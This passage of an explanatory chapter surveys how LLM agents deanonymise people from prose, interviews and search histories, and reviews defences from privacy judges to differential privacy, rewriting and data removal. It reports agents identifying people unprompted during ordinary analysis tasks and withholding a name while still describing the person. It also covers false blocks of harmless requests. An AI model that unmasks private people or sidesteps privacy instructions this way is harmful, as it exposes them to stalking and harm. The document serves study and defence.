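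Thirteen of the requests concern facts that the user never stated. In one, the user wants the assistant to forget how long they have lived in their home, which it can work out from where they live and when they moved in. The assistant has no note of that fact to delete, so it can pass either by deleting the notes that support the conclusion or by keeping them and not drawing the conclusion. Tennick's assistant would face the same choice if she had never mentioned her illness but asked it to forget that she was ill. It could delete its notes about her hospital appointments and her preference for tables near the toilets, which she may want it to remember, or keep them and withhold the conclusion every time somebody asked.

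## Agents that search the web for the person

Deleting notes from an assistant, or facts from a model's weights, does not remove what is already online about Nora Tennick. A search-enabled agent can find that material while it works on an answer, even if it starts without her name.

Earlier linkage studies depended on tables. Sweeney could match hospital records with a voter list because they shared several fields. Nell Garrow's articles about the tides have no fields to match. To identify the writer, someone would have had to read them all, work out what sort of person she was, and then search for her, and few people were worth that much effort.

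### From tables to prose

Language models can now do most of this work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide it into four steps. First, a model reads what a person has written and summarizes details that might identify them, such as their job, town, education and interests. The software then turns this summary into an embedding and finds the candidates with the most similar summaries. Next, a language model compares these candidates with the original text and picks the best match. Finally, the system estimates confidence in the match and names nobody if it is too low.

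For Nell Garrow, the first step might produce "works on ships, lives in a small port, has an adult son". The search might then return staff from several harbours, and the comparison might show that only one works where the tide times match those in the articles. The final step controls the balance between precision and recall. With a higher threshold, the system names fewer people but is right more often about those it names.

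### Hacker News users

Lermen and colleagues tested these steps on Hacker News, a technology forum. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each owner's forum account among about 89,000. They knew the right answers because the owners had linked to LinkedIn from their forum accounts. Before the test, the researchers removed these links, along with names and other direct identifiers.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
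|---|---|---|
| Classical method, adapted from the Netflix study | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then comparison by a language model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. Much of the gap therefore comes from the information lost in that step. In a more even comparison, Lermen and colleagues matched two halves of the same people's film discussions on Reddit and gave both methods the same titles, ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the language models found 2.8% of users and the classical method found none. People who wrote more were much easier to find. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common between the two halves and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

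The researchers also had an agent search the open web without giving it a list of candidates. They gave it summaries of 338 Hacker News users, again without names or links, and it correctly identified 226 of them (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Some of these users' posts were probably in the models' training data, so the models may have memorized a few of them. Lermen and colleagues point out that memorization alone would not explain why recall at 99% precision rose from 36.0% to 45.1% when the model reasoned for longer.

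### People who were not hiding

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their account to their real name. Lermen and colleagues concede that such people are probably easier to identify than the average user, because they may never have cared about anonymity. The researchers also left details such as employers and universities in the summaries given to the agent, which someone who did care might have avoided mentioning.

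They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people even if recall does not. In that case, lower recall would mean lower precision. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the system names the wrong person for about 0.46% of its targets. If it correctly identified only 1% of more careful users and made wrong guesses at the same rate, its precision would be about 69%.

Precision also falls when some targets have no match among the candidates. Let π be the share of targets who do have one. Let *t* be the share of those people whom the system identifies correctly, and *f* the share for whom it gives a wrong name. Let *g* be the share of the remaining targets for whom it names anybody at all. Then

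$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi f + (1-\pi)g}$$

From a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall at 90% precision would still be about 9% even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. The test is too small to support this estimate. The estimate requires *g*, the rate of wrong guesses on targets without a match, to be no more than about one in a million, but the test had only about 5,000 such targets. The estimate must therefore rest on seeing no wrong guesses among them. If *g* were actually one in 5,000, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none, and precision would be only about 4%.

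### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. It had removed names and some other details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work, and used an AI agent that could search the web to match six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Unless the publication has a single author, as a dissertation does, a match may leave several people who could be the interviewee.

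Lermen and colleagues searched for 33 of the scientists and judged that they had identified nine. Their agent named two more, but the transcripts contradicted those matches. None of the studies confirmed its matches with the people interviewed. Li compared methods, timelines and the make-up of research teams by hand, which makes a coincidental match unlikely but still possible.

Li told Anthropic about the matches a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But according to Li, the interviewer had told some participants that their comments would not be personally attributed to them.

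### Linkage that nobody requested

An agent can also identify someone while doing an ordinary task. Suppose the Garrowport harbour office gives an agent the staff rota and an anonymous health survey, and asks whether night shifts affect health. The agent might add that respondent seven, who has Crohn's disease, must be the pilot, because nobody else works those hours.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested this with pairs of invented datasets, each with ten people. Exactly one person appeared in both datasets, and only one dataset identified people. The researchers made three kinds of request. For example, they asked whether customers who write more reviews spend more, asked which customers appear in both datasets, or asked for a particular customer's anonymous record. The table gives the share of cases in which each model identified the person who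 appeared in both datasets.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

GPT-5 completed 87% of the ordinary tasks and rarely identified the person, so identifying the person was usually unnecessary. The tasks did require more than one table, which gave a model good reason to match the rows.

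An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's identification rate on ordinary tasks from 77% to 7%, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 97% to 92%. When the request was about a particular person, the same instruction reduced identification from 98% to 3%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 99% to 45%.

Ko and colleagues also studied real text. Their agent matched six of the Anthropic scientists, though the researchers could not tell whether these were the same six that Li had found. They also chose 40 search histories from those that the internet company AOL published in 2006, picking histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named the people behind 10 of them, and public records supported the matches. The agent also read 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked and identified one user. The researchers were certain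 of this match because the conversations came from their own group of at most twelve people.

### Interviews with known answers

To measure success properly, researchers need to know who each text is about. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, invented 822 interviews with real people. They chose people who had answered questions on the Reddit forum r/IAmA under their own names and had linked to web pages about themselves. One language model extracted facts from those pages, and another wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. The second model was told to hint at identifying details instead of stating them, and reviewers removed any remaining names. Thirty human judges tried to tell these interviews from real ones in the Anthropic dataset and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

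Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning level and search access. Eleven could search the web, but the researchers removed results from r/IAmA. The scoring was generous, since a model could suggest several people and got credit if any name was close enough to the right one.

The best five configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download. Without search, these two models and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the people, so their weights alone were enough to connect many of the descriptions with names.

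Even when Kimi K3 could search the web, the name often came from its weights. In 22.4% of all interviews, it searched for the correct name before seeing it in any results, so it must already have suspected who the person was. In another 19.1%, it searched for the name only after seeing it in the results. When Wen and Li switched off search, Kimi still identified 81% of the people in the first group but only 25% of those in the second.

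Finding the right page was the main difficulty. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time, but the best configuration found the name for only 53.3% of the interviews.

The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which names were correct. For the six strongest configurations, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of those rated high-confidence. Someone processing thousands of texts could therefore discard most of the wrong names automatically.

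### What the 48% means

These results do not mean that an agent could identify half the population, because all 822 people had chosen to talk about themselves in public. They included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 company heads or founders. Even among them, success varied widely by occupation. On average, the configurations identified 51% of professors with high confidence but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's subject, university and publications are easy to look up and together fit one person.

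The interviews also contained facts taken from web pages about these people, so the clues were likely to match something online, whereas real interviews often include details that appear nowhere else. When Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 people in the Anthropic dataset, they found only 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. The checks required several runs to produce the same name, which filters out random errors but not consistent ones. The lower figure is not directly comparable, because the search used different models and stricter rules.

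Tennick's position is different again. Little about her is online, but the harbour's staff list and one forum post might be enough.

### Masking, redacting and lying

Wen and Li tried six defences on 143 of the interviews, using 12 of the configurations as attackers. One defence, entity masking, removes names of people, organisations and places, and similar details. In another, they trained a small model to mark the passages that had helped attackers find the person, then deleted or paraphrased those passages. They also replaced true details with plausible false ones. In the last defence, they left the text unchanged and instructed the attacking model not to identify anyone.

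| Defence | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Most successful configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Entity masking and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase of identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Redaction of identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Privacy instruction | 0% | 21.6% | 58.0% |

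The last column matters because an attacker can choose the model. After entity masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3 alone achieved the same percentage. If both figures are right, the other eleven configurations identified nobody whom Kimi K3 missed, which would be surprising. With false details, at least one configuration succeeded on 69% of the interviews, compared with 56.6% for the best single configuration.

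Masking and entity keys both miss people whom a text describes without naming, for example by a job, a project and a few dates. Redacting the passages that attackers had used worked much better than masking, but removed about six times as much text.

False details reduced accuracy about as much as redaction while changing less text. However, Wen and Li inserted them using their list of true facts about each person, which someone publishing interviews may not have. Some models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and identified the person from the remaining facts. A defence that does mislead a model may lead it to name somebody else. In the main experiment, when models answered wrongly despite having the right name in their search results, they named another specific person in 81.6% of cases.

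Wen and Li drew the 143 interviews only from the 506, out of 822, in which at least one of the 12 configurations had identified the person, so the sample doesn't represent all 822. The sampled interviews also seem easier than the 506 as a whole. No single configuration identified more than about 397 people, or 78% of the 506, but the five strongest configurations scored between 95% and 97% on the sample. The results are useful for comparing defences on people whom an agent can already find, but not for estimating what share of all interviewees a defence would protect.

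Choosing interviews by earlier success also favours lucky guesses, since an agent searches differently each time. Some of the fall from 75.1% to 62.0% might therefore have occurred even if the researchers had repeated the test without masking anything.

A study of real text supports the result on masking. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. After a standard tool masked the interviews, three attacking models still found matches for 26 to 40 of them. The researchers' method, AURA, looks for details that could identify each person and rewrites those passages. With AURA, the models found matches for 0 to 7 of the interviews.

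AURA kept between 72% and 76% of the information meant to be preserved, while masking kept 95.6%. Another method randomly changes words, and its strictest setting prevented every match but kept none of that information.

### A name found and then withheld

The privacy instruction produced the lowest mean accuracy in Wen and Li's experiment, but its effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra with extended reasoning never gave the right name. The accuracy of GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning fell only from 61.5% to 58.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

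Agents sometimes left out a name that their searches had found. The 12 configurations named nobody in 989 of their 1,716 answers. In 37% of these, the person's name had appeared in the search results. In 58%, the answer still described the person, often with their occupation, employer or field of research. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview retrieved the right name for 62% of the interviews and described the person in nearly every answer that left the name out.

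If an agent refused to name Nell Garrow but described her as the only harbour pilot in a small port, a reader could identify her with one search. The developer could prevent some of these cases by applying a name filter to the agent's searches and the pages it reads, as well as to its answers.

Wen and Li conclude that tests should examine what an agent retrieves as well as what it writes. This is a reasonable standard for a company that runs its own agent, but it offers little protection against someone who runs an open-weight model, because that person can leave out the instruction.

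### From a name to a dossier

Once an agent has a person's name, it can search the web for other information about them. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of people who had agreed to take part. The agents did as well as professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

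The researchers also gave volunteers dossiers about themselves, compiled only from sources that anyone can query online. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 89 volunteers read their dossiers and rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About a quarter thought the information could seriously harm them or someone close to them. The typical volunteer estimated that a person would need 30 hours to compile the dossier.

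Some of the information was not stated explicitly anywhere. An agent worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. Another agent exposed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships. Like earlier attacks, the agents combined harmless facts to infer new ones, but they also collected the facts themselves. People with a lot to hide may have been less willing to volunteer, so the study cannot show how often an agent would find such secrets about others.

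### Forgetting in one model

Search can also restore a fact that a developer has removed from a model's weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, made a small Qwen model forget facts about public figures from the RWKU benchmark and then gave it search and other tools. They scored the model's responses from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct answer appeared in them.

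| Qwen3-4B | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After negative preference optimisation | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| After further training against looking up the target | Not reported | 47.5 |

With tools, the model that had supposedly forgotten these people revealed more about them than the original model did without them. Chen and colleagues then trained it in simulated searches, penalizing it for looking up or revealing the forgotten facts. This reduced the score to 47.5. The score fell from 48.2 to 12.5 on fill-in-the-blank prompts, but only from 69.9 to 52.7 on adversarial prompts, some of which ask for the name instead of giving it.

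Search does not always help a model recover a fact it has unlearned. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on the forgotten facts when it was given search tools after unlearning, but it also became much worse at answering other questions. Its altered weights may have conflicted with what it read. A more capable agent would probably handle such conflicts better, so poor use of search is not reliable protection.

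A developer that solved this problem would solve it for only one model. A colleague who got no answer about Tennick could ask another company's agent the same question, and that company may never have received Tennick's request. Open-weight models are even harder to fix, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it after the developer releases a corrected version. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* adds that users can remove the safeguards from such models and that nobody monitors how people use the models.

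Monitoring has limits on commercial services too, because summarising a profile or ranking candidates looks like normal use. Tennick would have to find and contact every developer separately, and the forum post about her illness would still be online, where their agents could read it and future models could be trained on it.

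## Protections that do not depend on a name

Some protections need no entity key, so they could cover Nora Tennick even if she had never contacted a developer. A company can use a model to check whether a question exposes a private person, or train a model so that no single document affects it much. Someone who holds a text can rewrite it before publishing it, and a web host can take a page down.

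### Judging what the question asks for

A judge is a classifier or a second language model that checks whether the conversation and draft answer reveal something sensitive about one private individual. The main model can also learn to make this check itself. A judge can assess the question about the harbour pilot's illness without identifying the pilot, because it only has to recognise that a small port has one or two pilots and that illnesses are private. A filter that compares texts with a list has to connect the pilot to Tennick first.

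The same judgement applies to four of the five questions about her. The other is who the pilot is. A shipping company may have good reason to ask that, so a sensible judge would allow it.

OpenAI (2025) describes such a rule in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The models must refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when that information is online, and neither users nor outside developers can switch the rule off. A model may give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one. OpenAI also counts excessive caution as a violation, such as refusing on privacy grounds to list estate agents in a Texas town. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects.

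Text that the user supplies is an exception. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names and phone numbers, the model should make it, because the user already has the information. A colleague could therefore have the model summarise or translate Nell Garrow's columns. The exception covers only material drawn from the user's text, so it presumably doesn't extend to a diagnosis that the columns don't mention. The model would have to detect on its own that it had moved from summarising to diagnosing.

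### What the companies forbid and what they test

The large developers also have rules for their users, and these often depend on the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans unmasking pseudonymous people or compiling dossiers on them in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It exempts journalism if the journalist has no such aim. The policy took effect in November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds.

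OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) depend less on the user's purpose. They forbid users to aggregate, profile or distribute people's private information without authorisation, and to classify people by inferring sensitive attributes. Taken literally, these rules cover the colleague who asks about Nell Garrow's health out of curiosity, whereas Anthropic's ban on unmasking people might not.

A judge sees only the text and cannot tell whether "Who writes the tide column in the Garrowport paper?" comes from a stalker or from an editor who wants to offer the writer a job.

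OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives test results for an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The company warned that scattered facts which reveal little individually could together give an unexpectedly full picture of someone's life. It gave the model new safety training and added a blocklist, but did not describe what was on the list. On 55 hand-written test cases, the model with these safeguards scored 0.96 for following OpenAI's rules on personal data, and a version without them scored 0.69. On 200 machine-written cases, the scores were 0.98 and 0.78.

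In July 2025, OpenAI tested a later product, ChatGPT agent, which scored 0.996 and 0.988 on two standard sets of personal-data questions but 0.932 on difficult conversations taken from real use.

None of these figures shows what share of blocked requests should have been blocked. Calculating that share would require the rate of false alarms in ordinary traffic, which such tests can't supply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company builds its hard test set around conversations that existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent normal use. OpenAI also measures unnecessary refusals, and it found that GPT-6 Astra made fewer of them than its predecessors while handling harmful requests more safely.

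### Twenty wrong blocks for every right one

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to expose a private person, and a judge catches 95% of these attempts but wrongly blocks 2% of other requests. All these rates are invented, but 95% and 2% would be respectable for a classifier. The table shows what happens to a million requests.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that target someone | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
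| Other requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,930 blocked requests, 950 were real attempts, or 4.5%. The judge classifies about 98% of all requests correctly, but most of its blocks are false alarms because harmless requests are so much more common than real attempts. Catching the last 50 attempts would hardly change this. To make half of the blocks correct, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 2% to just under 0.1%.

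A second judge could check whatever the first one blocks. If the two made their mistakes independently, false alarms would fall to 0.04% and about 69% of the remaining blocks would be correct, though the pair would catch only 90% of the real attempts. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, since different models will often flag the same harmless questions. Running the judge only on questions about private individuals may help more. If one in 20 of those were a real attempt, 71% of the blocks would be correct even with the original error rates.

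The errors would affect some users more than others. A request for a pancake recipe is unlikely to be misjudged, but a journalist who wants to know who runs an anonymous smear campaign asks nearly the same thing as a stalker, as does a historian tracing a patient through old hospital records. People who share a name with a protected person, or who ask about themselves, can also look like attackers. So can a son who asks what his mother, the harbour pilot, can eat with Crohn's disease, because his message links an illness to a job that identifies her.

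Anthropic says that a block does not by itself mean a user has broken the rules. It lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards, and names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI offers appeals against mistaken enforcement. An appeal is useful to someone who has lost an account, but few people will file one over a single refused answer, and a reporter on deadline can't wait for the result.

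A judge can't guarantee protection either. If every rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a persistent user would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. A developer can reduce that chance by watching for repeated attempts. Questions that are harmless individually and reveal something only in combination are as hard for a judge to catch as they are for the auditor of a statistical database.

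### Limiting what one document can teach

Differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used for its 2020 statistics, can also limit what a model learns from any one record. It applies to the training procedure. Let *M* be that procedure, which includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ in one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

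$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If ε is 0, the model can't learn anything from the record. The factor is about 2.7 if ε is 1 and about 7.4 if ε is 2.

Private training usually changes how the model learns from each example. For each example, ordinary training computes a small adjustment to all the weights. Private training shrinks every adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, adds up the adjustments from a large batch, and adds random noise to the total. The size limit stops an unusual example from having an outsized effect, and the noise hides whether that example was included.

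Before querying the model, a neighbour thinks there is a one in 400 chance that Tennick has Crohn's disease. If the two cases, that she has it and that she doesn't, differ only in whether the forum post about her illness was in the training data, the model's answers can multiply the neighbour's odds by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, ignoring δ. With ε = 1, the chance rises to at most 0.7%.

This limit holds however the neighbour words the question, whether it mentions the name, the alias, the job or the son's mother. It also holds for any number of questions in any combination, because all the answers come from the same trained weights. No other method discussed here offers such a mathematical guarantee, and Tennick doesn't have to ask for it.

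### When the same fact appears ten times

The guarantee covers one record, but one person can appear in many. Suppose *k* records mention Tennick's illness. If they are removed one at a time, each removal changes the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so removing all *k* changes it by a factor of at most e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. The table uses ε = 1 and leaves out δ, which also grows with *k*.

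| Records that mention the illness | Largest possible factor | Highest chance the neighbour could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 148 | 27% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 98% |

With ten records, the factor is e<sup>10</sup> and the guarantee allows near certainty. The percentages are upper bounds, and a real model may well reveal much less, but a developer can't promise Tennick anything useful based on a bound of 98%.

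A developer could instead apply the guarantee to all of a person's records together. This is feasible when each record belongs to an account, as with messages typed on a phone. But grouping by account would put the forum post about Tennick with the other posts by the acquaintance who wrote it. To group everything about Tennick, the developer would have to recognise her under her name, her pen name and her job, which is the problem that differential privacy seemed to avoid.

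Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch with differential privacy, using ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of passages from the training data.

The guarantee lowered the model's quality. Google put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of questions correctly, while Gemma 3, a model of the same size without the guarantee, answered about 40%. Some of that loss follows directly from the guarantee, because a model that may not learn much from any single document will miss facts that few documents mention, whether the fact is an obscure person's illness or an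 obscure river's length.

Google acknowledges that VaultGemma's protection weakens when a fact is repeated. If only one training sequence contains a fact, the model has essentially not learned it, but if many do, the model can generally supply it. For ten sequences, an ε of 2 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million.

Differential privacy is also designed to let a model learn general patterns. Thousands of documents describe the symptoms of Crohn's disease, and removing any one of them would change the model very little, so a privately trained model can still learn those symptoms. If someone then pastes in Nell Garrow's columns, the model could combine that knowledge with details in the columns to infer her diagnosis. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the model receives after training, including search results.

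### Rewriting the text first

Anyone who holds a text can remove identifying clues before a model reads it. The experiments on Reddit comments and the Anthropic interviews showed that masking names and places isn't enough.

In adversarial anonymisation, one language model reads a text, guesses the writer's private attributes and lists the clues it relied on. Another model rewrites those passages, changing as little as possible. The two repeat these steps until the guesses become vague or wrong. Suppose one of the columns contains the sentence in the top row of this table.

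| Version | Text | What a reader can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Home from my infusion at St Bride's by eleven, in time to bring the grain ship in. | She has a long-term illness and pilots ships |
| Names and times masked | Home from my infusion at \*\*\* by \*\*\*, in time to bring the grain ship in. | The same, without the hospital |
| Clues made vaguer | Home from an appointment by late morning, in time for the tide. | She had an appointment |
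| Clue replaced | Home from the dentist by eleven, in time for the tide. | She went to the dentist, which is false |

In a 2025 paper, Staab and colleagues, who ran the earlier Reddit study, tested the method with 13 language models on real and synthetic comments. It hid personal attributes better than commercial masking tools and kept the text more useful. In a study with 50 people, participants consistently preferred its versions.

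IncogniText, by Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024), goes further and steers the attacker towards a wrong answer, as in the table's last row. Across eight attributes, it reduced the share that a model could infer by more than 90%, so a share of 70% would fall below 7%. The method may suit an anonymous forum comment, but it would be a bad way to prepare a medical interview or a witness statement, where a reader relies on the details.

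Yang, Zhu and Gurevych take the purpose of the text into account with a method called RUPTA. One model checks whether an attacker could still name the person, another checks whether the text still serves its purpose, and a third rewrites it to satisfy both. In their tests on short biographies, the purpose was to recognise a person's occupation. Tennick's occupation is the fact that singles her out, so a publisher who needs to keep it in the text can't also hide who she is in Garrowport.

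AURA, the rewriting method tested on the Anthropic interviews, lost about a quarter of the information it was supposed to preserve. Whether that is too much depends on how the text will be used. A researcher counting how many scientists use AI for coding could probably do without the lost information, but one studying how scientists in a particular field use AI could not.

Another weakness of all these methods is that they stop rewriting a text when today's attacker fails, and the author can't withdraw the text when a better attacker comes along. A text may also pass the check on its own but reveal more when combined with others. If one column gives away an age and another a street, checking each column separately will find little wrong with either.

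### Warning the writer

A milder option is to leave the text alone and warn the writer about what it reveals. The University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a dataset for training models to do this, with nearly 250,000 real chatbot queries in several languages and more than 150,000 marked phrases. An AI system judged whether each message revealed something private about the user, marked the phrases that did and wrote a short explanation. The researchers used the results to train small models that can run on a phone, so checking a message doesn't require sending it to anyone.

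Shaojie Tang, one of the researchers, says the small models can detect privacy risks better than much larger ones that lack this training. The comparison probably favours the small models, because the same process produced the labels used to train and test them. A small model that had learned the labelling system's errors would score well for repeating them. The university calls the study preliminary.

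OpenAI (2026) published proposals from a privacy hackathon, including Ghost, an agent on the user's own device that would warn about possible inferences from a post before the user publishes it. A tool like that might have warned Tennick that her hospital mornings and her remarks about toilets point to a bowel disease. She could then have decided whether to cut one of them.

A warning would not have helped with the forum post, because she didn't write it. The Buffalo tool checks for private facts about the user, so an acquaintance who typed "our pilot has Crohn's" might not see a warning.

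### Taking the material out at the source

A developer can filter the training data before a model learns from it. OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and masks personal information in training data and can distinguish an official business address from a private person's contact details. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the company released a tool of the same name in April 2026 for masking names, addresses, account numbers and private dates in other people's documents. OpenAI also filtered the training data of GPT-6 Astra to reduce the amount of personal information in it.

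Masking direct identifiers works well for phone numbers, which have a recognisable form and can't be used once they are removed. It works less well for sentences. If a filter masks only the name in the post "Nora Tennick, the pilot in Garrowport, has Crohn's disease", the model still trains on a sentence that connects the pilot directly with the illness. Questions that use her name become harder to answer, but questions that describe her without it stay as easy as before, or become even easier. Removing the whole sentence would avoid this, but the filter would have to recognise that the sentence concerns one identifiable person, and it would make the same sort of errors as a judge.

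Filtering one company's training data also leaves the page online. Delisting only hides it from searches for Tennick's name. Only the site that hosts the post, or the acquaintance who wrote it, can delete it. If either does, every search-enabled agent loses access to it at once, including agents run by people who ignore the developers' rules. Copies in archives and in models that have already trained on the post would remain.

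Data brokers are harder to deal with one by one, because they buy from each other and collect the same records again. Consumer Reports tested several paid removal services in 2024 on people-search sites, which sell home addresses and the names of relatives. After four months, only 35% of the listings had disappeared. Opting out by hand removed about 70%, but took up the volunteers' time.

California has tried to replace all these requests with one. Under its Delete Act of 2023, the state opened a platform called DROP on 1 January 2026. Residents can use it to tell every registered data broker, more than 500 companies, to delete their data. The law required brokers to begin processing the requests on 1 August 2026 and to check for new ones at least every 45 days. A broker that fails to delete a person's data faces a fine of $200 a day for each request.

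The platform reaches only brokers that register. In January 2026 the state's privacy agency fined Datamasters, a Texas company, $45,000 for failing to register. The firm had been selling contact details for millions of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and bladder incontinence. A broker like this could easily sell a similar list of people with Crohn's disease, and a person on it would have no reason to suspect that it existed.

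The law also exempts some data, including public records such as the voter lists that Sweeney used. It covers brokers rather than forums or newspapers, so the post about Tennick would stay up even if Garrowport were in California.

### What each protection asks of the protected person

The four approaches differ most in which questioner they stop.

| | Casual user | Persistent user | Someone who knows her | Search-enabled agent |
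|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Usually stops them | Weaker with every attempt | Works if it sees that the description fits one person | Works only on agents whose operator installs it |
| Differentially private training | Strong for facts in one record | Equally strong | Equally strong | No effect on what it reads online |
| Rewriting | Strong for the rewritten text | Strong until a better attacker comes along | Weak, since they can supply the missing clues | Reduces matches, often at the cost of detail |
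| Removal at the source | Strong once future models train without the page | The same | No effect on what they already know | Strong if no copy remains |

The protections also burden different people. A judge adds some computing to every conversation and turns away thousands of harmless users. Private training makes the model worse for everyone, and a developer has to choose it before training begins, so it can't help someone who asks for protection later. Rewriting a text makes work for its publisher and leaves readers with less detail. Removal burdens the developer least and the protected person most, because she has to find the pages, persuade their owners to take them down and check again the following year.

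Tennick can benefit from private training without telling anyone anything about herself. The other methods work better with more information about her. A general judge may not detect that only one person fits "the woman who boards the grain ships", and she could fix that only by giving the company a list of her jobs, habits and relatives. A tool that rewrites her columns has to be told, or infer, that it should hide her illness.

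DROP asks residents for such details because a broker can delete a record only if it can tell whose it is. Residents confirm that they live in California and supply their name, date of birth and ZIP code, along with any email addresses and phone numbers they want to cover. The date of birth and ZIP code, which Sweeney used to find people in nameless records, here help find the records that people want deleted. The platform converts the details into coded strings, and brokers compare these with codes computed from their own files. This keeps a broker from reading details that it doesn't already have. However, an old address or a misspelled surname can prevent a match, so residents can submit more versions of their details.

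## What data protection law asks for

California's deletion platform works only when a broker's file matches the details a resident has typed in. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, does not require such a match. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and people are identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly". The article's list of identifiers includes not only names but also location data and facts about someone's physical, economic, cultural or social identity.

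The sentence "The harbour pilot in Garrowport has Crohn's disease" is therefore personal data about Nora Tennick. Because it concerns her health, companies may process it only on narrower grounds than other personal data. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU Court of Justice extended this stricter protection to data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact, such as a partner's name that reveals a person's sexual orientation. The references to hospital mornings in Nell Garrow's columns might be protected for the same reason.

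In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that a press release can make a person identifiable without naming her. The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a release about a research grant in Greece. It did not name the scientist in charge, but it revealed her sex, her nationality, the size of the grant and that her father worked at the university. A journalist later named her. The lower court had held that the release did not make her identifiable, but the Court of Justice found that the details together could allow people who worked in her field and knew her career to recognise her. The case fell under the separate data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

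### When searching gets cheaper

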